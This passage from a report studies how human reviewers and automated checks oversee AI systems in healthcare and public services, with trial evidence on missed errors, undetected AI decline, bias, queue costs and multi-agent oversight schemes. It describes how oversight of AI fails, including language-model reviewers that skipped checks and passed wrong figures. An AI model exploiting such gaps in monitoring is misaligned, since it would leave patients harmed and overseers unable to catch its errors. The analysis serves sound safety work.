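The wrongly expanded abbreviations in the discharge trial may have survived for a similar reason. Once the software has replaced a doctor's shorthand with ordinary words, a reviewer who reads only the finished document cannot tell that the original was abbreviated. By contrast, someone who corrects a dictated note can compare it with the recording, and *For the record* reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

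Checking medical advice takes more work. Ashoo divides it into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, confirming that the AI interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether they support its conclusion for this patient. The conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is accurate. The AI's explanation is a poor substitute for these checks because the same model wrote it, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

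Reviewers do not necessarily catch more errors when the stakes are higher. In the experiment where junior clinicians caught 15.8% of a model's fabrications, they did no better when the consequences were more serious, and 13% of them caught none. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. A reviewer who meets all four could still approve a false statement because nothing in the file contradicts it.

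### Failing to notice that the AI has got worse

Reviewers are also supposed to report when a system gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a November 2026 trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 of the 48 volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

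At 0% reliability, a physician could be right only by contradicting the AI. The physicians' 58% accuracy therefore means they overruled it more often than not, yet most did not report a decline. They seem to have rejected individual answers without concluding that the system was failing. They had also added little while it was working well, since at 90% reliability they were 81% accurate and would have done better by accepting every answer.

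The trial covered one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. In the last stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard with what they saw. Few real systems fail so abruptly, and the researchers describe the results as initial evidence.

A slow decline could be even harder for one person to notice. Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 3% to 6%, and a physician who reviews 50 cases a week catches half of the errors. She would go from correcting about three errors a month to about six, which could easily look like bad luck. Across a service with 10,000 cases a week, reviewed by people like her, weekly corrections would rise from 150 to 300. Neely reports that the researchers recommend that organisations monitor corrections this way. It would work even with mediocre reviewers, provided they did not start accepting more errors as the AI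 got worse.

### Discriminatory recommendations

Unfair recommendations are also easier to detect across many cases than in one. Recommending a man over a woman may be reasonable in a single case, but a system that does so a thousand times when the applicants are equally qualified is discriminating. Even so, EU law relies partly on individual overseers to prevent discrimination.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game about repaying a loan. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals were shown 12 pairs of these people as applicants. They chose between the two in each pair and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.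 Some professionals worked alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans.

Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each applicant's gender and nationality had counted.

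These overseers often didn't follow the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still changed who was chosen, because even a weak influence adds up when it always favours the same group.

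In interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment used small payments and artificial tasks, so it gives a poor estimate of the effect's size in a bank or a benefits office. An agency looking for such bias should compare approvals and refusals between similar applicants from different groups, rather than wait for a caseworker to object.

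### Do the proposed remedies work?

One popular proposal is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer, a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing. This did not help in the heart-sound trial. Physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time in the final stage, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because the trial was small, the result is stronger evidence that the method can fail to help than that it does harm.

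Other results conflict. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, though people liked it less than easier interfaces. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in the trial by Everett and colleagues that varied who answered first, both orders produced better results than conventional resources.

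Having reviewers make a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation can protect a patient only if that judgment is sound. A physician who opens the lisinopril request without knowing about the potassium supplement might write "renew", see that the AI agrees, and become more confident in the mistake.

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons has not reliably protected against its errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report mixed results from earlier studies, some of which found that explanations increase over-reliance.

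Showing sources is more promising, if reviewers open them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with language models as reviewers. When the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 9 of the 40. When the prompt gave the true rate, the models looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. Across the whole experiment, the models corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it.

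People may behave differently, but the result supports making some checks compulsory. For example, a renewal service could keep the approval button locked until the physician has opened the laboratory record.

All 44 physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had taken an AI training course, so the trial could not test Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference. It could show only that the course did not fully protect them.

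Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings reduce the influence of AI errors on people. In their first experiment, 175 students classified invented tissue samples by colour with help from a biased AI. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias made participants less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. But in the third, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI. The task was simple enough to do unaided, so this result does not show that people would be better off without AI on harder cases.

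A warning about a particular case may be more useful than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in its advice on three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, both derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and the light would presumably stay green if all three models made the same mistake.

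A second human reviewer has the same weakness. Amoei and colleagues point out that another reviewer improves safety only if they don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Someone who reads the same incomplete file after seeing the first reviewer's approval is unlikely to add much.

Neely recommends planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Managers can then see when they can't rely on review, though the test doesn't by itself improve anyone's judgment. The measured catch rate depends heavily on the mix of errors. In the discharge trial, a manager who planted only unsupported statements might have estimated a catch rate of about 82%, while one who planted only wrong abbreviations might have estimated 27%. Since planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, a service should model them on mistakes its own AI has made and check the result against natural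 errors.

### How much laboratory tasks exaggerate

One objection is that these experiments make human review look worse than it is because their AIs failed unusually often or abruptly. This objection is strongest for the heart-sound trial, where the AI ended up wrong every time. It also applies to the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, in which the labels carried no information and the physicians had nothing else to go on. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to real practice.

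Frequent errors increase the number that get through, but they do not necessarily lower the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers miss 70% of errors and 4 of every 18 drafts are faulty, about 16 of every 100 patients receive a faulty message. If only 3 in 100 drafts are faulty, about 2 do. But reviewers who rarely see a mistake may become less attentive, so the miss rate could rise above 70% in ordinary service. Neely adds that physicians who know they are in an experiment are probably more careful than someone who approves AI outputs fifty times a day.

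AI-written documents may contain errors about as often in practice as in the simulations. *One note in three* examined 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of them. That figure depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. When the researchers changed only the instructions to their checking models, the share of suspected errors that the models confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0%. Even so, 4 faulty drafts out of 18 is not an unrealistic rate for a simulation of patient messages.

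The reply doesn't apply to the discharge trial, where the AI made its own mistakes on real patients' documents. It also does little to weaken the discrimination result, since a biased model is likely to favour the same group consistently. A better objection to that result is that a hiring manager who will work with the person they hire for years might take more care than someone choosing a stranger to do sums.

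### Measuring reviewers in ordinary service

The discharge trial could count missed errors because the researchers had both the AI's draft and the final document. Any service could keep both, and outside assessors could then check a random sample, including outputs that reviewers approved unchanged, by comparing each draft with a recording, a laboratory result or a fresh interview with the patient. If 3% of outputs were wrong, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 60 errors. If reviewers caught half of them, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points. Separate estimates for omissions, factual mistakes and unsuitable drugs would need a larger sample.

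Such a count would not show whether the same staff would have made fewer mistakes without the AI. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, with 17 physicians and six simulated patients, that compared unedited AI drafts, AI drafts that physicians had edited, and documents the physicians wrote themselves. A larger trial could make the same comparison on real cases, with assessors scoring the unedited drafts but nobody sending them to patients. It would show how many errors review removes and how many errors people introduce.

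Testing whether reviewers notice a decline in the AI's performance is harder, because no service should degrade an AI that is advising patients. A service could instead mix old cases into the reviewers' queue, with answers from a gradually worsening version of the AI, and intercept those answers before release. A random half of the reviewers would also see a weekly chart of corrections across the service, including the test cases. Researchers would record how many wrong answers each group approved before someone reported a problem. If neither group reported one in time, the service would need a rule that automatically suspends the AI when corrections pass a set level.

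## How much review work each safeguard leaves

A rule that suspends the AI immediately sends every case to human reviewers. In the invented service described earlier, which handles 10,000 cases a week, that would raise the reviewers' work from 100 hours a week to 500. The table shows how much work each safeguard would create on its own, based on three minutes per case and the error and catch rates assumed for that service.

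| Safeguard | Cases for people each week | Hours | Errors corrected, of 300 | Minutes per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | 10,000 | 500 | 150 | 200 |
| Deferral trigger | 2,000 | 100 | 90 | 67 |
| Fixed limits | 187 | 9 | 90 | 6 |

Fixed limits appear to leave very little review work here, but someone has to decide each blocked case from scratch, which probably takes longer than checking an answer. At ten minutes each, the 187 cases would take 31 hours. Reviewing everything takes the most work per error corrected, but it also corrects the most errors.

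False alarms make up most of the trigger's load. Of the 2,000 cases it flags, 1,820 are sound. Delays and refusals then create more work, because people phone to ask what is happening, appeal or apply again:

review time = (cases × minutes per review) + (calls × minutes per call) + (appeals × minutes per appeal)

If one in ten of the 2,000 people phones for five minutes, and 40 people appeal, at 30 minutes each, the calls and appeals add about 37 hours to the original 100. If one in five decisions also leads to a new request, including decisions on repeat requests, the 2,000 cases eventually become 2,500 reviews.

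### Why a nearly full queue matters

Even a service with enough reviewer hours for the week can leave people waiting, because cases arrive unevenly. The simplest model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer is busy for a share *b* of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = average review time × b / (1 − b)

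| Cases per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait with 3-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

Increasing the load from 16 to 19 cases an hour makes the wait almost five times as long. At 20 an hour, the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue has no stable average length.

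The waits would be half as long if every review took exactly three minutes. Sharing a queue helps more. If four reviewers, each busy 95% of the time, took cases from one queue, the average wait would be about 13 minutes instead of 57.

An hour's wait hardly matters for most prescription renewals, but it could matter a great deal for a patient with chest pain. A long queue also puts pressure on the reviewer to work faster. At 19 cases an hour, cutting the average review from 3 minutes to 2.5 would reduce the wait from 57 minutes to under 10, so a manager who sees waiting times but not missed errors would be very tempted to shorten reviews.

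Removing false alarms also shortens the wait, without hurrying anyone. In Utah's pilot, physicians considered 31% of handovers overly cautious. If a reviewer who was busy 95% of the time no longer received that share of cases, the average wait would fall to about 6 minutes. It is hard to remove these cases without also letting through cases that need a person.

### What the Swedish mammography trial saved

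The best trial evidence that selective review can save work without loss comes from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European programmes, and radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either this double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

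In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after looking for themselves. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

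| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women without cancer called back | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings on difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, and extra consensus meetings or needless recalls did not offset the saving. The rate of interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's limit of a 20% increase but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the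 next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

MASAI supports selective *second* review. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial provides little evidence about a renewal service in which the AI decides most requests alone. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing which examinations got a second reading and how much came from the marks on the images. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

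The radiologists also rejected many of the AI's warnings. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the group's 1,110.

Using AI as one of two readers can reduce reading work but increase arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this arrangement on 275,900 past cases. Disagreements that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, while the human workload fell by 30–45%, depending on how long arbitration takes. The saving works out to 45% if arbitration takes as long as one ordinary reading and 30% if it takes as long as four.

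### Soft alerts and alert fatigue

Reading images is the radiologists' job in breast screening, whereas a soft alert interrupts a clinician who is doing something else. Each interruption may be short, but the total time can be large. According to *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, one prescribing system produced 197,288 alerts in three years. At ten seconds each, these alerts would have taken about 550 hours.

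Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision, for example when the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or the physician plans to monitor her. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that experts considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly justified, while the share of drug interaction overrides considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

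| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides that experts considered appropriate | Unjustified overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% | 19 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |

The interaction figures come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, and the kidney figures from the study that counted 197,288 alerts. The last column is a rough estimate, because experts examined only samples of the overrides. The interaction sample came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

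Clinicians overrode the interaction and kidney alerts at fairly similar rates, but the two need different remedies. Most of the overridden interaction alerts were unnecessary, so the clinic could remove or narrow many of them. Most of the overridden kidney alerts were warnings the physician should have acted on. A hospital that switched off the alerts clinicians ignored most often would remove the kidney alerts first.

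Clinicians who override many alerts may be reading them carefully and rejecting the bad ones, so a high override rate does not prove *alert fatigue*, the habit of dismissing warnings. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of fatigue in the studies they reviewed, and the most common reason clinicians gave for an override, "Will monitor", explained little. It would be better evidence of fatigue if clinicians responded to justified alerts less often over time.

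Evidence that interaction alerts help patients is also weak. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The plausible effect ranged from a 44% reduction in the odds of these interactions to a 34% increase, so a useful effect remains possible.

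### Rare errors are easier to miss

Removing false alarms saves time, but even a reviewer with plenty of time may miss errors when they are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. When the share of images that contained one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

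The usual explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report something. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that the effect comes mainly from this change in the standard of evidence, and that radiologists and airport screeners show it too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that attention drifts more often when targets are rare. If that is right, shorter sessions might help more than instructions to be less strict.

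When a service judges a better automated check, it should consider whether reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 outputs, 300 of them wrong, and miss 20% of the errors, so 60 get through. The service then adds a filter that corrects 80% of the errors before review, leaving 60 wrong outputs among the 10,000. If reviewers still missed 20% of these, 12 would get through. If they missed 40% because errors had become rarer, 24 would get through.

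Patients would still be better off than before, with 24 residual errors instead of 60. But the reviewers would catch only 36 errors in the same 500 hours, instead of 240. Filtering increases residual errors only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. For example, if a filter removed a quarter of the errors, a 30% miss rate would have to rise above 40%.

A deferral trigger has the opposite effect, because errors are more common among the cases it flags. MASAI used this deliberately by showing radiologists the risk scores. The aim was to create a "beneficial bias", with fewer false alarms in low-risk images and fewer missed cancers in high-risk ones. But a reviewer who knows a case is "low-risk" may miss the same error that the AI missed.

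These experiments mostly concern visual search, which is a different task from checking a prescription against a record. Caruso and colleagues also compared target rates of 1–30% with rates of about 50%, so their evidence doesn't show how much worse reviewers get when errors fall from 3% to 0.6%.

In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people received feedback after each case on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that, without feedback, low prevalence can even make people quicker to report a target. Reviewers still need to hear about their mistakes, but feedback that concentrates on missed errors may be safer than repeated confirmation that sound cases were sound.

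Planted errors, which Neely recommends for measuring reviewers, can also make errors seem less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among shapes like an L. Only 10% of the 250 real images contained a T. Adding 50 images with known targets, or a block of 50 images, half of them with targets, improved detection in the real images, with almost no false alarms. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Planting only dose errors might therefore not help a service's reviewers notice missing blood tests.

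Planted cases also take time to review. Becker and colleagues added one for every five real images. In the single-reviewer queue, that rate would keep the reviewer busy 96% of the time instead of 80%, and raise the average wait from 12 minutes to 72. A service would have to plant far fewer cases or add staff.

### Deferring less when reviewers are busy

The deferral threshold discussed earlier treats the cost of a review as fixed, but a review costs more when other people are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, propose a rule that adjusts to the queue. It passes a case to an expert when

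cost of an error × AI's chance of error > cost of the review + added cost of waiting

The last term covers the delay that one more case would cause for everyone behind it in the queue. If experts were always free, then with an error cost of 1 and a review cost of 0.25, the rule would defer to an expert whenever the AI was less than 75% accurate. As the queue grows, that threshold falls.

The system starts with no data on how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence, and it can estimate this only from expert answers to the cases it defers. If the AI gets its first few answers right by luck at some confidence level, the system may stop deferring those cases and so never collect the expert answers that would correct its estimate. The proposed algorithm avoids this by using a cautiously low estimate of accuracy until enough expert answers have accumulated.

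Saketos and colleagues tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions with small language models. On the medical questions, confidence predicted accuracy poorly. The better model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its answers agreed. A simple rule that treated the confidence score as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the new algorithm. On the mathematics questions, where confidence was more informative, the simple rule did about as well as the algorithm's standard version.

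For a public service, the proposal has serious gaps. It assumes that experts are always right and treats every error as equally serious. When the queue is full, the AI decides every new case, even the doubtful ones. The lisinopril patient with the overdue potassium test might therefore see a physician when the service is quiet but get her tablets without seeing one when it is busy. A service could avoid this by letting the threshold vary only for low-risk cases and making high-risk cases wait for a reviewer.

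### Reviewing the cases where review helps most

A second proposal concerns which cases to review first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the most suspicious answer is not necessarily the best use of a reviewer's time, because the reviewer may be unable to correct it. They rank answers by

review value = risk of error × ease of correction × seriousness ÷ cost of review

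In the earlier example of three renewal requests, a physician would have lowered the chance of a wrong decision by six percentage points for the patient with the overdue test, but by only one for the riskier patient with contradictory records.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. When 20% of the answers (144) could be reviewed, almost all of those that each method selected were wrong.

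| With 20% of answers reviewed | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers still uncorrected after review | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The second ranking selected about 102 correctable errors for review, compared with 43 for the first. These counts come from a constructed benchmark in which the researchers planted the errors and assigned each kind a value for ease of correction and seriousness. No human reviewers took part, and an error counted as corrected if a fixed set of rules could repair it from the available data.

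That scoring suits a wrong number in a table better than a dangerous prescription. A physician who cannot tell what the right dose is can still stop the wrong one, which protects the patient but would earn no credit under this scoring. Ranking by review value also left a larger total of unreviewed error when Park and colleagues weighted the errors by seriousness. In one run, it left unreviewed every answer that exaggerated the scope of the evidence. A service that adopts the idea should count a block, a phone call or a new test as a successful review, and should keep some mandatory reviews for grave errors that are hard to fix.

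### Setting a review budget

To apply any of this arithmetic, a public service needs local measurements:

- **Arrivals by hour.** An average hides the busy periods. If a reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour but 24 arrive in each of three morning hours, 12 people will be waiting at the end, and the last will wait 36 minutes.
- **Minutes per case, with their spread.** The service should time blocked cases, deferred cases and appeals separately, and include phone calls and repeat requests.
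- **False alarms by trigger.** Experts should judge a random sample of handovers and overrides, so the service can narrow the triggers that waste time and keep those that people wrongly ignore.
- **Catch rates at different workloads.** Comparing quiet days with busy ones could mislead, because the cases may differ. The service could instead randomly assign reviewers to see 10, 15 or 20 cases an hour, with outside assessors checking a sample of the results.
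- **Harm from delay.** The service should record what happens to people while they wait, including missed doses and requests that people abandon.

With the figures assumed earlier, the trigger's 100 hours of reviews came to 137 once calls and appeals were included. To keep reviewers busy no more than 80% of the time, the service would need about 171 staffed hours. If it could pay for only 120, it would have to narrow the trigger, accept longer waits or leave more cases to the AI. Officials should choose among these options before the queue fills up, and publish their choice. Otherwise, reviewers will decide for themselves how to cope, by spending less time on each case.

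## What automated checks cost to run

A service that cannot hire more reviewers can spend money on computing instead, hoping that better automated checks will send fewer cases to people. In a hypothetical example, a clinician earns $60 an hour, so a three-minute review costs $3. If one request to a language model costs 2 cents, including the answer, the service could make 150 requests for the price of one review.

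| Check | Extra model calls per case | Effect on waiting time | Can it run offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lookup | None, if the facts are already in data fields | Negligible | Yes, on an ordinary laptop |
| One confidence score from the original answer | None | Little or none | Yes, with an openly available model |
| Several repeated answers, compared | Usually 4–19 | Small if the calls run at once, many times longer if they run in turn | Yes, but slowly on one machine |
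| Second model that checks the first | Usually 1–3 | A few seconds | Yes, if the machine can run both models |
| Several models that discuss or escalate a case | From a few to about 20 | From a few seconds to more than six minutes | Possible, but often too slow |

### Rules and single scores

Comparing a dose with a maximum requires no model. A rule needs model calls only when the facts it checks are in free text. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a small language model turn each patient's record into fixed fields. A program then followed the treatment guideline, and the model wrote up the result.

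On a multiple-choice test, the rule-based system took 2 calls and 1.1 seconds per case. A system in which several AI agents discussed each case took about 21 calls and 152 seconds, with almost the same accuracy (69.4% against 69.7%). On a second test, the rule-based system reached the right conclusion 96% of the time and the discussion system 77%. Both systems used the same small model on the same local hardware, so a larger model might narrow the gap.

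The rules still depended on accurate reading of each case. In a test on lung cancer cases, the team replaced the fixed fields with a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the cancer's stage. The rules' treatment scenario then matched the clinicians' in 25% of cases, down from 67%.

Confidence scores can take almost as little computation. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) timed several methods of finding unsupported words in 100 hospital discharge summaries, using one data-centre graphics card. The table gives each method's accuracy on AI-written summaries with one medical model. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.02.

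| Method | Time for 100 summaries | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's signals in one pass | 5–10 minutes | 0.04–0.07 |
| Reading the summary with and without the hospital record, then applying a trained classifier | About 17 minutes | 0.16–0.28 |
| Methods based on repeated sampling | 7–8 hours | 0.11–0.13 |

The task for the slow methods was harder than comparing ten answers to one renewal request. One method prompted the model to explain every sentence ten times. Xiao and colleagues also had to adapt methods designed to judge whole answers, which may partly explain those methods' low scores. If the card drew about a kilowatt, the slow methods would use 7 to 8 kilowatt-hours for the 100 summaries, and the trained classifier would use about 0.3.

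The classifier needs experts to mark errors in past summaries and access to the model's internal signals, which a commercial service may not provide. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes another method with the same trade-off. It uses extra computing during training to avoid generating the 5 to 20 answers per case that repeated sampling typically requires.

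### Ten answers instead of one

The cost of repeated sampling rises roughly in proportion to the number of answers, according to *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026). Most of that cost comes from generating the answers, because a much smaller model can compare them.

In the invented example, ten answers instead of one add nine calls, or 18 cents a case. The number of reviews they must spare to pay for themselves is

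reviews spared per 100 cases = 100 × extra cost per case ÷ cost of one review

To break even, repeated answers would have to eliminate 100 × $0.18 ÷ $3 = 6 overly cautious handovers per 100 requests. Utah's pilot had about 9 per 100, so repeated answers would have to eliminate two-thirds of them.

They would also have to do this without letting more errors through. If each wrong output costs $100, one more missed error per 1,000 cases adds 10 cents to the average cost per case. The check would then have to eliminate more than 9 reviews per 100 cases instead of 6.

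A cheaper design would generate ten answers only for cases that another trigger has already flagged. If that trigger flags 20% of cases, the extra calls cost $3.60 per 100 cases and pay for themselves if they spare 1.2 reviews. But this design cannot find errors among the unflagged cases.

Evidence that repeated answers are worth the money is mixed. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested diagnosis from clinical notes and found that repeated sampling barely improved the accuracy of the final answer, while using about 19,000 tokens per note instead of 1,900 for a single answer. A token is a word or part of a word, and companies charge by the token. Disagreement among the answers could still help to identify doubtful cases, but a service would need to test whether this reduces the number of human reviews.

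### The example at current prices

The 2-cent price depends on the length of the request and the answer. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) describes a heart-disease system that uses about 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per case. The table applies current prices to a call of that size. The price for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the other two come from OpenAI.

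| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of one call | Reviews that ten answers must spare per 100 cases | The same, if the service stores the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.9 cents | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 3.6 cents | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 4.5 cents | 13.5 | 8.1 |

The assumed price of 2 cents is therefore about twice the cost of a GPT-6 Sol call and about half that of a call to either of the other two models. The last column includes the discount for reusing stored input, since all ten requests contain the same patient record, but leaves out a small charge for storing the text. Anthropic also lists half-price rates for batch processing, which could suit routine renewals that can wait.

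Long answers can change the result far more, because providers usually bill a model's reasoning as output. If GPT-6 Astra produced 5,000 output tokens per call instead of 500, one call would cost 27 cents. Generating ten answers per case would then have to prevent 81 reviews per 100 cases to cover its cost, and a service would do better to pay for the reviews.

### A second model as checker

A single checking call at 2 cents pays for itself if it spares one review in every 150 cases. Some checkers need several calls. *MedGuards* (2026) describes a system that detects, locates and corrects errors in clinical notes in separate steps. The system increased the time per note from 1.6 to 7 seconds. At the paper's prices for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and very cheap model, the system's tokens cost about 0.13 cents per note, compared with 0.02 cents for a single call.

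Running calls in parallel limits the delay from making more of them. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compared one AI agent with several working in parallel. The parallel agents made 1.7 times as many calls and cost 1.9 cents per question instead of 0.95, but the average wait rose only from 15 to 19 seconds.

Reviewing a checker's false alarms usually costs more than running the checker. The most sensitive omission check that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 6.2% of sound notes. If each flag led to a three-minute review, 100 sound notes would create about $19 of unnecessary work, while checking all 100 with one call each would cost $2. A more expensive model would be worth buying if it avoided even a few of those false alarms.

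### Tiered Agentic Oversight

The most elaborate checks imitate a hospital hierarchy. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system that handles a health case as follows:

1. One AI agent lists the expertise the case needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist. Another assigns those roles to up to three tiers, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third.
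2. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence and reasons, and states whether the case should go higher. Agents in the same tier can discuss it.
3. A single agent's request, or the tier's joint decision, can trigger escalation. The next tier can accept the case or return it with comments. Second-tier agents accepted 85% of escalations, and third-tier agents accepted 70%.
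4. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision. The system can also ask for a person.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system answered 62% of medical triage questions correctly, compared with 57% for the best alternatives. The correct answer is the one that fits a specified ethical principle, such as fairness, so the score does not measure diagnostic skill.

Kim and colleagues also removed or rearranged parts of the system to see which mattered. Assigning agents to different tiers worked better than putting them all in one. Removing the first tier hurt performance most, but it also removed three agents, while the third tier had only one. Using the strongest models only in the first tier worked about as well as using them everywhere and required fewer resources. This is a reason not to save money by using weak models in the first tier, because any error that tier fails to escalate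 never reaches the stronger models.

The tier-removal results need caution because the paper defines lower scores on the underlying benchmark as safer but treats higher scores as better in its results. This may simply be a reversed scale.

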